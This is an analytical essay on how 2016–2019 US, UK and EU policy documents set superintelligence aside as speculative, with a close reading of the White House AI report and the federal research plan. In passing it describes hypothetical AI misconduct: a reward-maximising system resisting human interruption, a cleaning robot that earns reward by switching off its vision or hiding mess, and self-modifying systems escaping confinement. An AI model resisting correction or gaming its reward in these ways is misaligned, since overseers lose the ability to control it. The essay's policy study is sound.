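# How US, UK and EU policy documents of 2016–2019 set superintelligence aside as speculative

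## General AI, superintelligence and the documents that judged them

Between 2016 and 2019, public bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union published reports, research plans, resolutions and guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI). These documents mostly covered self-driving cars, jobs, privacy, bias and research funding. Many also included a few paragraphs on machines that might one day match or exceed human intelligence and escape human control. No such machine existed, and nobody could show that one ever would. Officials therefore had to decide whether a danger that might never arise should affect policy at the time.

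Most of the documents deferred the risk from superintelligence rather than denying it. They acknowledged that it might be real but gave it little or no role in policy for the time being. This attitude persisted into the 2020s. In 2025 *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, described policymakers as inclined to dismiss such concerns as overblown and speculative. The article agreed that more urgent AI risks deserved most of policymakers' time, but called it crucial that they understand the larger threat.

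### What the terms mean

Narrow AI performs specific tasks, however well, but cannot carry that ability over to unrelated ones. The usual example in 2016 was AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory Google DeepMind that plays the board game Go. That March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, records that DeepMind told MPs AlphaGo could do nothing besides play Go. Spam filters and the voice recognition on a phone are also narrow AI.

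General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks. A single system that could win at Go, translate a contract, understand what it committed each party to and then learn bookkeeping would be a large step towards AGI. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee used translation to show how the programs of 2016 fell short, since they could translate a text without understanding it.

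Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), a sceptical lecture by a veteran AI researcher, points out that the definition has to mention many fields because a pocket calculator already outdoes everyone at arithmetic and a chess program outdoes everyone at chess, yet neither is superintelligent. A system would qualify if it were better than the best physicists at physics, the best lawyers at law and the best generals at strategy. The term still needs explaining to legislators. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), Lord Tarassenko recommended a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, on which level 1 corresponds to an unskilled person and level 5 to superhuman AI.

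Recursive self-improvement is AI designing better AI, which designs better AI in turn. Suppose a company sets an AI system to work on the training methods for its successor. The successor does the same job somewhat better, so the next improvement comes sooner, and the one after that sooner still. People call the supposed rapid result an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did most to spread the idea, expressed the speed of the process as

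dI/dt = O/R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it and R is the difficulty of improving it further. Everything turns on how O and R change. Suppose the system does its own improving, so that O grows in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R also rises in proportion to I, because the easy gains go first, then O/R stays constant and intelligence climbs in a straight line. Wilks called the equation decorative, and it is true that nobody has a usable function for either O or R. It does at least locate the disagreement. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the main White House report on the subject, allowed for both outcomes: its writers described the explosion but thought it just as plausible that machine intelligence would go on rising gradually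 after passing the human level.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sent the White House an example in 2016. A learning algorithm that tries to maximise its future reward has an incentive to resist human interference, because interference may reduce that reward. The algorithm would not need to hate people or be conscious. The example appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a selection of public comments compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI.

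General AI, superintelligence and loss of control are separate ideas, though popular accounts combine them into one story in which general AI improves itself, becomes superintelligent and escapes human control. General AI might improve only slowly, a superintelligent system might stay under control, and people might lose control of something much less capable. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society of AI researchers, told the White House that trading programs in financial markets already made decisions faster than people could monitor them.

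### How the question reached governments by 2016

Worry about superintelligence is about as old as computing. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think better than people do, and the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. For decades the subject belonged mainly to science fiction. Bostrom's book argued in detail that a superintelligent system would pursue whatever final goals it had, that those goals need not match human ones, and that a system with the wrong goals might cooperate while weak and turn on people once strong. Bostrom thought value alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals match what people want, should be solved before such a system existed.

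Wilks found most of this unpersuasive. He said Bostrom assumed without argument that a superintelligence would keep its goals fixed, even though it could by definition override its programming, and never explained where hostile values would come from. He also complained that the book had little to do with the methods AI researchers used. The objection about fixed goals is fair, but the one about hostility is weaker, because an indifferent superintelligence with the wrong goal could still do harm.

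Famous supporters brought the idea to more people than the book could. Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, among them the AI textbook author Stuart Russell, wrote in 2014 that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". Elon Musk and Bill Gates voiced similar fears. In July 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington technology think tank, held a public event on whether policymakers should worry or whether the talk was hyperbole, according to its *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015).

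The warnings would probably have had less effect without the success of deep learning, in which a computer adjusts the connections among many layers of simple units until their output fits a large set of examples. On a well-known image recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of about 5 percent. The National Science and Technology Council conceded that the pace had surprised experts. These successes were still narrow, and AAAI complained to the White House that victories such as AlphaGo's had given the public a false impression of general, transferable intelligence.

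In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops on AI, one of which dealt with safety and control. In June it asked the public for comments and received 161 responses. The ones that MIRI excerpted disagree sharply:

- The Future of Humanity Institute listed four research problems that it considered ready for funding, among them how to supervise a system when feedback is sparse and how to keep it interruptible.
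- AAAI reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and in the same submission called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering.
- The US Chamber of Commerce held that fears of rogue AI rest on a misunderstanding, because AI operates within the parameters that humans permit.
- The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, advised officials not to speak in alarming terms about a risk that nobody could quantify.

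The UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its inquiry in March 2016 because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee invited submissions on points that included social, legal and ethical issues, but not superintelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute and three like-minded organisations still submitted evidence, as listed in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016).

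### How much authority each document carries

The weight of a policy document's statements about superintelligence depends partly on who endorsed them. The October 2016 White House report comes closest to a government stating its own view. A subcommittee with members from some twenty departments and agencies, including the Pentagon and the CIA, developed it. A senior committee of the National Science and Technology Council then reviewed the text and concurred, and President Obama's science adviser and chief technology officer signed the covering letter. The report only made recommendations, however, and the next president, who would take office in about three months, was free to ignore them.

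The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), a companion to the White House report, has the narrower purpose of setting objectives for federally funded research. It states that it does not set policy on the use of AI, or even the research agenda of any single agency. Its influence comes through funding. Federal spending on unclassified AI research was about $1.1 billion in 2015, and the plan's task force was looking for problems that industry was unlikely to fund. Safety research for machines that nobody can yet sell is an obvious candidate, so it matters whether such a plan mentions long-term risk, even though it binds no regulator.

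In the UK, a select committee's report must be distinguished from the government's reply, which is what commits ministers. A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that takes evidence and makes recommendations, which the government may reject. The Institute for Government's *Select committees* explains that only backbenchers may sit on one, which excludes ministers. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, the government has undertaken to reply within two months where possible, but replies often come late. UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* dates the Commons report to 12 October 2016 and the government's reply to 16 January 2017, 96 days later. The House of Lords also sets up temporary committees that study one issue and then disband. One of these was its committee on AI, whose report UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI,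 says Lords committee* announced in April 2018.

The European Parliament is elected, but it ordinarily cannot initiate legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near monopoly on proposing laws, according to *Parliament's right of legislative initiative* (2020), a briefing from the Parliament's researchers. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, consolidated text, 2016), a majority of all members of the Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission can decline, but it must give its reasons.

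The robotics resolution was such a request. A working group delivered the draft on 31 May 2016, according to the European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*. The full chamber passed the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. A statement's position in a resolution also matters, because the opening recitals, which begin with "whereas", give background, while the numbered paragraphs that follow make the requests. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) puts the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect in a recital and the call for research into long-term risks in a numbered paragraph.

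The EU's ethics guidelines have the least official standing. The Commission convened the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, and Commission staff helped prepare its work, but in the draft of December 2018 the group took sole responsibility for the contents and warned readers not to treat them as an official position of the Commission. The group received more than 500 comments on the draft before it presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). A change between the draft and the final version therefore reflects what the experts came to accept after consultation, not necessarily what the Commission thought.

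The European Parliament's draft robotics report appeared in May 2016. The White House report, the US research plan and the Commons report followed in October 2016, the UK government's reply in January 2017, and the European Parliament's resolution in February 2017. The Lords report came out in April 2018. The EU guidelines appeared in draft in December 2018 and in final form in April 2019.

### Remote, disputed or covered by present work

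Officials who set superintelligence aside relied on one or more of three judgments. The first was that general AI is decades or more away. The second was that experts disagree about when it will come, or whether it can. The third was that near-term safety work, meaning research and rules on the security, privacy, reliability and accident risks of existing systems, is also the best preparation for anything worse.

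These claims concern a date, the state of expert opinion, and which policies work, and any of them can hold without the others. If experts all agreed that general AI was a century off, it would be remote but undisputed. If half of them expected it in ten years and half never, it would be disputed, and nobody could call it safely remote. Someone who expected it next year could still believe that work on today's systems was the best available preparation.

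Each of these reasons for deferral depends on a further assumption. Remoteness justifies waiting only if a warning will come in time to act on it. Obama made that assumption openly in a 2016 interview with *Wired*, quoted by MIRI, when he said that if general intelligence came into view over three or five decades, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. Disagreement is a reason to wait only if waiting would do little harm if the pessimists are right. The claim that present work covers the risk holds only if methods for today's systems also work for far more capable ones. AAAI came close to asserting this when it told the White House that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system.

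People can also accept one of the judgments but reject deferral. The European Parliament, for example, placed superhuman AI in the long term but still asked for research into long-term risks. The US Chamber of Commerce did not fit this scheme because it denied that the danger made sense, and so had nothing to defer.

In its 2016 White House report, the National Science and Technology Council put general AI at least decades away, noted that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries ahead, and held that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. These three judgments support one another less than they seem to. The earliest estimate was only fourteen years off, which weakens the claim that general AI was at least decades away. If near-term policy should be the same either way, the date hardly matters, and the other two judgments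 add little to the case for deferral. Together, though, the three make that case harder to rebut, because a reader who shows that general AI could arrive early still has to show that near-term safety work would not be enough.

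## The White House report of October 2016

In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the National Science and Technology Council gave about one page to general AI and far more space to drones, self-driving cars and the training of AI workers. On that page, the council defined general AI and then judged how much officials should worry about it. It returned to the subject fifteen pages later, when considering how to monitor progress in AI.

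### Workshops and a request for comments

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, gathered outside opinion partly through five public workshops, held with universities and other partners between 24 May and 7 July 2016. They took place in Seattle, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, New York and Washington, D.C. More than 2,000 people attended, and over 3,500 watched the Washington, D.C. event online. The Pittsburgh workshop, held with Carnegie Mellon University, dealt with safety and control. The others covered law, public benefits, emerging topics and the economy.

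OSTP also asked the public for written comments by 22 July and said it would not consider replies of more than 2,000 words (OSTP, 2016). That left little room to argue about superintelligence, especially as safety and control was only one of eleven topics. Ed Felten and Terah Lyons released the 161 replies on 6 September, five weeks before the report appeared (Felten and Lyons, 2016). Both also worked on the report, Felten as co-chair of the subcommittee that developed it and Lyons as the subcommittee's executive secretary.

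OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) collected replies from Google, Boeing and the chipmaker Nvidia, as well as from a truck driver worried about automation. Another reply said only "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably a reference to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A tally of such varied replies could not have shown what experts believed about general AI, and the council did not attempt one.

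### A chasm, and a consensus without a source

The council called general AI a "notional" future system and wrote that a "broad chasm" seems to separate it from the narrow AI of the day. As evidence, it noted that researchers had tried for decades to reach general AI by expanding narrow solutions and had made little headway. It explained in a footnote that narrow AI is a set of separate problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods, so researchers could not extend the solution to one into broad intelligence.

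That history justified some caution. But the council itself dated the current wave of progress to around 2010, and decades of failure with older methods are weak evidence about methods that had worked well for only six years.

According to the council, the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" was that general AI would not arrive for decades at least, and its Committee on Technology agreed. "Private-sector" probably just means "outside government", because the council also used the term for the universities and scholarly societies that co-hosted its workshops.

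The footnote to this sentence gives estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries ahead, which is too wide a range to show a consensus, and cites no survey, paper, workshop or named expert in support of one. It then describes past forecasts that were too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. Early forecasts about machine translation were also much too hopeful. The council warned that it is "tempting but incorrect" to see success at one task and imagine a machine with much broader abilities.

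In all of these examples, people expected too much. OSTP also had a recent example of people expecting too little. DeepMind had pointed out in its reply to OSTP that many people had considered Go an unsolved "grand challenge", and that after decades of work the strongest programs still played like human amateurs, until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. If the council had listed AlphaGo alongside Simon's chess forecast, the footnote would have supported a different lesson, that experts misjudge the pace of AI in both directions.

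Some of the replies support the consensus. In a passage excerpted by MIRI, the AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, wrote that most experts believed superhuman, broadly intelligent systems were decades away and might never exist. DeepMind thought it would be several decades before AI could begin to take account of the social and cultural context behind human judgments. These are informed opinions, but the ACM group gave no figures for its colleagues' views, and DeepMind spoke only for itself.

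The council's section on monitoring cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave general AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. The covering letter, however, calls human-level machines "very unlikely" in the next 20 years, or before October 2036. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, since few people would think something very unlikely by 2036 but as likely as not by 2040.

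In a footnote on the same pages, the council cited two reviews of past forecasts as reasons to expect that forecasting AI would be difficult. One large review found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The other examined 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012 and found that most put general AI within the next 20 years. These findings apply equally to the council's own statement, since "not for at least decades" is also a forecast more than ten years ahead.

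### From the explosion to the verdict

The council then considered what might follow general AI, and outlined the idea of an intelligence explosion. In what it called a dystopian vision, people could no longer understand or control the resulting machines, and would at best lose control of their destiny and at worst go extinct. It also described a more positive view, in which intelligent systems work as people's helpers, trainers and teammates and are designed to operate safely.

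The council associated the dystopian vision with science fiction and "some influential industry leaders", and the positive one with "many researchers". This could easily give readers the false impression that the people who knew the technology did not worry about superintelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute's reply to OSTP had named prominent AI researchers who did, including Stuart Russell, DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. The passage mentions none of them. The contrast between the two visions is also misleading, because the worried researchers also wanted helpful machines that operate safely, but doubted that anyone knew how to build them.

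The council also did not explain why a superintelligent machine would do harm. MIRI had written in its own reply that the concern is that a machine pursues its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals differ from what people intended, not that it becomes conscious and rebels.

Something very similar appears 25 pages later in the report. In its discussion of safety and control, the council quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop. The paper describes a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it finds no mess. The robot could earn it by cleaning the room, but also by switching off its own vision, covering the mess with something it cannot see through, or hiding from people who might point out new messes. The council treated this as a practical problem for robots of the near future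 and did not connect it with the earlier passage on superintelligent machines, which mentions the fear without describing a mechanism.

The White House report concludes that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It bases this conclusion on policy rather than on when such AI might arrive, arguing that the measures the government should adopt in the near-to-medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified.

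A little notation shows why this is a powerful argument if its premise is true. Let p be the probability that the fears are justified. Let J(a) be how well a policy a turns out if they are, and N(a) how well it turns out if they are not. The expected value of the policy is

p × J(a) + (1 − p) × N(a)

If one policy scores highest on both J and N, it also scores highest on this sum, whatever the value of p. Officials then do not need to settle when general AI will come or whether an explosion is likely, because the answer would not change what they do. The argument depends on the premise that a single policy is best in both cases. The council asserted this but did not set out which measures would be right in each case and compare them.

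The council came closest to a defence in its next sentence. It wrote that the best way to build the capacity to deal with "longer-term speculative risks" is to attack the less extreme risks already visible in security, privacy and safety, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage their challenges. The work on visible risks would be worthwhile in any case, but a government that was sure superintelligence was impossible would have no reason to pay for research on managing it, which may be why the council wrote "almost".

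At the end of the passage, the council conceded that prudence calls for some attention to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, but said such concerns "should not be the main driver" of AI policy. This is a weaker claim than the verdict a few lines earlier, because a concern can influence policy a good deal without being its main driver. The Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and OpenAI had not asked for these concerns to be the main driver.

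### What the replies asked for

The replies to OSTP differ sharply about the danger. The US Chamber of Commerce assumed that fears of rogue AI depend on machines acquiring a will and consciousness, an idea that MIRI disowned. AAAI blamed popular commentary by prominent people from outside AI for spreading the idea of superintelligence, and warned against curtailing research because of it. The ACM group complained of "celebrity non-experts" in the excerpt that MIRI published. It also worried that people who overrate AI may use it carelessly, and that the resulting disappointment may turn them against AI research.

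The Future of Humanity Institute thought that human-level AI might be possible in the coming decades. It warned that without significant research on safety and control, people might eventually struggle to ensure that such systems behaved as their designers intended. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that "over the very long term" AI systems would have to understand their users' values and be aligned with them. He suggested that public funding could help researchers address the problem before serious harm occurred.

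The two sides held similar views on policy. The Future of Humanity Institute called regulation based on these concerns "extremely premature and undesirable", and MIRI also advised against broad regulation. The Niskanen Center wanted officials to hold back until the prospect of harm became realistic, but it quoted with approval a call from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with long-term risks, to support AI safety research. The Chamber of Commerce wanted government to support basic research into safety and bias. Of these groups, AAAI, which was sceptical about superintelligence, came closest to proposing a new restriction. It asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them.

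The council reported a general consensus among the commenters against broad regulation of AI research or practice. So its claim that the right policies were nearly the same either way had some basis in the consultation, where people who feared superintelligence and people who dismissed it gave similar advice about regulation. They did not give the same advice about everything, however. The groups concerned with long-term risk made several requests that the sceptics did not:

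- **Money.** The Future of Life Institute wanted at least 5 percent of AI funding to go towards robustness, interpretability, value alignment and safety. Five percent of federal spending on unclassified AI research in 2015 would have been about $55 million.
- **Cooperation.** MIRI and the Future of Life Institute wanted policies that encouraged AI developers to work together. The Future of Life Institute explained that developers who believe they are in a race have more reason to cut corners on safety.
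- **Expertise.** The Future of Humanity Institute advised the council's subcommittee to consult research groups that already studied the long-term risks of AI.
- **Theory.** Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted researchers to start developing a theory with which they could reason about a superintelligent machine before anyone ran it, even as a test.

The last request conflicts with advice the council printed. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, argued in Pittsburgh that extensive testing was the most effective safeguard because AI algorithms were so opaque. He said developers should list many possible bad outcomes and test for each one. Critch thought this try-it-and-see approach was useful for the systems of 2016 but wrong for the final development of superintelligent machines. The council did adopt a strict principle that nobody should deploy a system without justified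 confidence that it is safe and controllable. But that principle applies to deployment, and Critch was worried about what might happen while a system was still in the laboratory.

There was more overlap on research topics. The Future of Humanity Institute had recommended four problems for funding, and two of them also appear in the list that the council quoted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*: how to supervise a system when feedback is scarce, and how to prevent it from earning its reward by destructive shortcuts. The list does not include how to stop a system from resisting when people interrupt it, or how a system can infer what people want when they are not perfectly rational, which are the two problems most directly connected with loss of control and value alignment.

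None of the four requests became a recommendation. In *White House OSTP Report*, a response from a computing research body that had co-hosted a workshop, Wright and Hager (2016) counted 23 policy recommendations, none of which concerns superintelligence. One asks the government to prioritise "basic and long-term AI research", but "long-term" describes how long the research takes, not how distant the danger is. The council justified this recommendation on economic grounds, arguing that private firms underinvest in research that pays off slowly and that more AI would raise productivity. It left detailed research priorities, including those on safety, to the companion research plan.

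AAAI had more success with its call for a field of AI safety engineering. The council recommended that AI professionals, safety professionals and their professional societies work towards such a field, but left out the funding AAAI wanted for it.

The report follows the sceptics on the science. The chasm it describes between narrow and general AI, its estimate of when general AI might arrive, and its warning against reading too much into single successes all resemble points in the AAAI and ACM replies. It also accepts the worried groups' points that prudence requires some attention and that long-term challenges deserve research, but it assigns no funding, agency or deadline to either.

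### Watching for general AI

The council was more specific about how the government could tell when to return to the question. It suggested surveying experts repeatedly to track changes in their opinions, and analyzing trends in publications and patents. It also suggested prediction markets, which give participants a financial incentive to forecast accurately. Most basic AI research in 2016 came from academics and from companies that published their findings, but the council warned that progress would become harder to monitor if competition made companies more secretive.

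The council considered it particularly valuable to identify milestones that might foreshadow a leap in capability. At the workshops and other meetings, officials asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. The researchers tended to give one of three answers:

- **Broader and less structured tasks.** Narrow systems gradually take on more kinds of work until a single system covers a wide range. The council's example was a housecleaning robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning.
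- **Unification of methods.** AI relied on separate methods for different applications. A milestone would be a single method that could handle work that had previously required several.
- **Transfer learning.** A system applies what it has learned on one task to others. For example, a model that can translate English into Spanish might use that knowledge to learn Chinese-to-French translation, or how to write poetry in Russian, much more quickly.

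These answers are partly rival theories of how general AI would come about. The researchers who pointed to transfer learning thought it would come from solving specific technical problems rather than from broadening narrow systems or merging methods. Anyone monitoring progress would therefore have to watch for all three signs and decide what it meant if only one appeared.

Some of the signs are also easier to check than others. An observer can compare a cleaning robot with a human cleaner, but there is no obvious point at which methods count as unified. In July 2016 DeepMind told OSTP that it designed its algorithms to be "general", meaning that they could perform well on a wide variety of tasks "straight out of the box". On a generous reading, unification was already under way. This matters because the council had given the need for separate methods as a reason for the chasm between narrow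 and general AI.

The council made three recommendations. It wanted its subcommittee on AI to monitor the field, keep the list of milestones up to date and report regularly to senior officials. It also wanted the government to watch for milestones in other countries, and industry to tell the government how AI was progressing, including whether companies were likely to reach a milestone soon. This last recommendation relied on the goodwill of companies that the council thought might become more secretive. None of the recommendations included a plan for what officials should do if they learned that general AI was closer than they had supposed.

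### Obama's interview and the first reactions

Barack Obama expressed much the same view in his *Wired* interview that October. According to MIRI, he considered general AI "a reasonably long way away" and had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term security. He said he had spoken to people such as Elon Musk who were concerned about superintelligence, and he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general AI was approaching, though he thought it might never come. Robohub, a robotics news site, quoted him as saying that most people were worried about whether a machine would replace them at work, not about the singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion.

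Obama's position depends heavily on the benchmarks, because he was counting on later generations to see general AI coming. If it came in 2030, the earliest date in the council's range, many of the officials who read the report in 2016 would still be working and would have to deal with it themselves.

MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI "reasonable", and expected them to inspire a more sustained conversation among researchers. It singled out the advice to invest in research on longer-term capabilities, which appears in the council's assessment of superintelligence but not among the numbered recommendations. MIRI had reason to be pleased, since it had asked for research and no broad regulation, and the council had endorsed both in general terms. The White House had also seriously discussed a subject that the Niskanen Center wanted to leave to science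 fiction novels and school debating clubs.

*White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) was far more critical. Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the author of a 2002 book on superintelligent machines, objected to the council's remark that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. He thought AI should be compared to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. Because the mind has a physical basis, he argued, technology will inevitably produce brains better than human ones. Wealthier people would have larger artificial brains, which would make them wealthier still, until a few very intelligent minds had left everyone else behind. Ordinary people would not understand the language of those minds and would have no part in the most important policy discussions.

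Hibbard suspected that the officials knowingly understated the impact of AI to avoid alarming the public. He offered no evidence of this motive. The Niskanen Center had urged officials not to discuss AI in alarming terms, but that does not show that they toned anything down for that reason.

Hibbard's complaint about policy is stronger. The council had recommended open data standards for AI, and transparency for federally funded systems that state and local governments used to make important decisions about individuals. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of every advanced AI system. He accepted that openness might help people who wanted to build dangerous AI, but he pointed to Volkswagen, which had hidden its emissions cheating in software protected as a trade secret, as proof that secrecy was dangerous too. He wanted the government to detect and analyse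 powerful AI systems around the world, much as it already did with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Unlike the council, he thought that a government that took AI's future impact seriously would already be acting differently in 2016.

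## US federal research plans and the JASON study, 2016 to 2019

The White House report kept superintelligence out of current policy, but the National Science and Technology Council called in its companion research plan for research on machines that rewrite their own software and on how to keep such machines aligned with human goals. A research agenda can accommodate a speculative risk more easily than regulation can, because a few grants will have cost little if self-modifying machines never appear, while rules that restrict AI development impose costs as soon as they take effect.

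### Two sentences on self-modifying machines

Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, led the task force behind the plan. The fourth of its seven strategies concerns safety and security. The council gave four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe:

- They may meet conditions that nobody considered during design.
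- If they go on learning after release, their behaviour may become hard to predict.
- Their performance depends on the people who use them, and people vary.
- Programmers may fail to translate human goals into computer instructions, so that the system pursues the wrong goal. The council called this "goal misspecification".

MIRI had described much the same failure to OSTP as the real danger from superintelligence, but here it is treated as an engineering problem that can affect AI of any ability.

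The council then named five areas for investment, the last of which was "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It gave this area two sentences. In the first, it warned that AI systems may eventually become capable of recursive self-improvement, which it defined as software making substantial modifications to itself. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes an AI system that designs a separate, better successor. In the second sentence, the council asked for research on four tasks.

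One task is to build systems that monitor whether their own behaviour still fits their designers' original goals. If a hospital's scheduling program rewrote its own planning code overnight, for example, a monitor would compare the new version's decisions with those goals. But someone has to state the goals in a form the monitor can use, so misspecified goals can make the monitor fail too.

The council also wanted confinement strategies, which prevent a system's release while people are still evaluating it. This partly addresses Andrew Critch's worry about the laboratory stage.

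Under value learning, a system would infer the values, goals or intentions of its users, as the Future of Humanity Institute had wanted.

The most ambitious task is to develop value frameworks "provably resistant to self-modification", so that a system's goals would survive every change it made to itself. Testing alone gives much weaker assurance. If each rewrite has a 1 percent chance of corrupting the goals, independently of the others, the chance that they survive n rewrites is

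0.99ⁿ

which falls to about 37 percent after 100 rewrites. A proof that no permitted rewrite can alter the goals would stop the risk from accumulating. The council did not suggest how anyone might construct one.

None of the four tasks covers a system that resists interruption, a problem the Future of Humanity Institute had also raised. The council came closest in its passage on trust, where it noted that people tend to trust complex systems when they can take back control at will, as in a vehicle with manual controls. It did not consider a system with an incentive to stop people from taking back control.

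Still, the council drew its safety research from people who worried about advanced AI. A footnote to the strategy cites three works: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research priorities co-written by Stuart Russell, and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI.

### General AI as a goal of federal research

The same plan also recommends research to develop general AI. In the first strategy, on long-term investment, the council wrote, again without citing a survey, that most AI researchers believed general AI was "still decades away" and that reaching it would take a sustained effort. It also said there was "no general consensus" on the point, although it had claimed one in the White House report that same month.

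The White House report kept general AI out of policy because it was thought to be far off, while the research plan treated the long wait as a reason to fund research early. The council noted that deep learning and the World Wide Web had each needed more than thirty years of research before they produced major benefits. If research on controlling general AI is equally slow, the same reasoning favours starting that early too. The council did not draw this conclusion, and it did not make work on general AI conditional on progress in safety. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, later objected to this part of the plan. In the first item of its *Recommendations to OSTP*, CSET calls for caution in long-term research that could produce general-purpose AI.

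### What changed by June 2019

The Trump administration asked for comments on the plan in September 2018 and received nearly 50 responses. According to the National Science and Technology Council, none called for removing any strategy. In its June 2019 update, the council reprinted the 2016 text of all seven strategies, put a new passage in a shaded box at the start of each, and added an eighth strategy on partnerships with industry.

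| Subject | October 2016 | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term safety and value alignment | Two sentences naming four research tasks | Same wording |
| Arrival of general AI | Decades away, according to most researchers | Same wording |
| Goal misspecification | One of four safety challenges | Same wording |
| Summary of the safety strategy | AI should operate in a "controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner" | AI should be "reliable, dependable, safe, and trustworthy" |
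| Section on the current state of AI | Little progress towards general AI, but milestones in narrow AI coming faster | Cut |
| Attacks on AI systems | One of five research areas | Also the main theme of the new safety passage |
| Containment | Confinement of systems under evaluation | Also a call for methods that keep pace with AI's capability |

The long-term passage survived, but that is only weak evidence that the new administration cared about it, because the council kept nearly everything in the seven strategies and warned that some details might be out of date. Someone did edit the footnote on safety research, which listed one author of the survey on catastrophic risk as "K. S." in 2016 and as K. Sotala in 2019.

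The new safety passage mostly concerns attackers, whereas the 2016 passage on self-modification describes a danger that requires no attacker. The council wrote that researchers now understood better how AI could "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing". Its examples were inputs altered to fool a system, corrupted training data, and attacks that extract private information from a trained model. It conceded that technical solutions "remain elusive".

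In 2019 the council added a sentence that bears on more capable AI. The council wanted methods for the safe creation, evaluation, deployment and containment of AI, and said they "must scale to match the capability and complexity of AI". The White House case for deferral depends on such methods, but the council presented them as a requirement for future research, so nobody could yet rely on them.

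The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a November 2019 briefing for Congress, said that experts "generally agree" general AI is "many decades" away. This was a stronger claim than the council had made three years earlier, when it reported a majority view that general AI was decades away.

### The executive order and the money

Donald Trump launched his administration's AI initiative on 11 February 2019 with *Executive Order 13859*, which does not mention general AI, superintelligence or loss of control. The order discusses safety only in connection with testing and deploying AI and releasing government data. It defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which describes spending and does not distinguish narrow from general systems. The administration reprinted the research tasks four months later, so the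 omission does not show that it rejected the long-term concern.

The order could have helped those tasks indirectly. It directed research agencies to prioritise AI in their budgets. Each year, they also had to identify the relevant programmes and estimate the spending on each. But the order did not require them to report safety research separately, let alone research on long-term risk.

The 2019 update gives the best available indication of where the money went, because the council listed new agency programmes in it under each strategy. Under safety and security, it listed guidance on automated vehicles from the Department of Transportation and a general commitment by the Defense Department to lead in "military ethics and AI safety". It also listed three research programmes on attacks against AI systems, SAILS, TrojAI and GARD. Two of them came from IARPA, which Matheny directed in 2016.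 None of the entries concerns value learning, confinement or self-modification.

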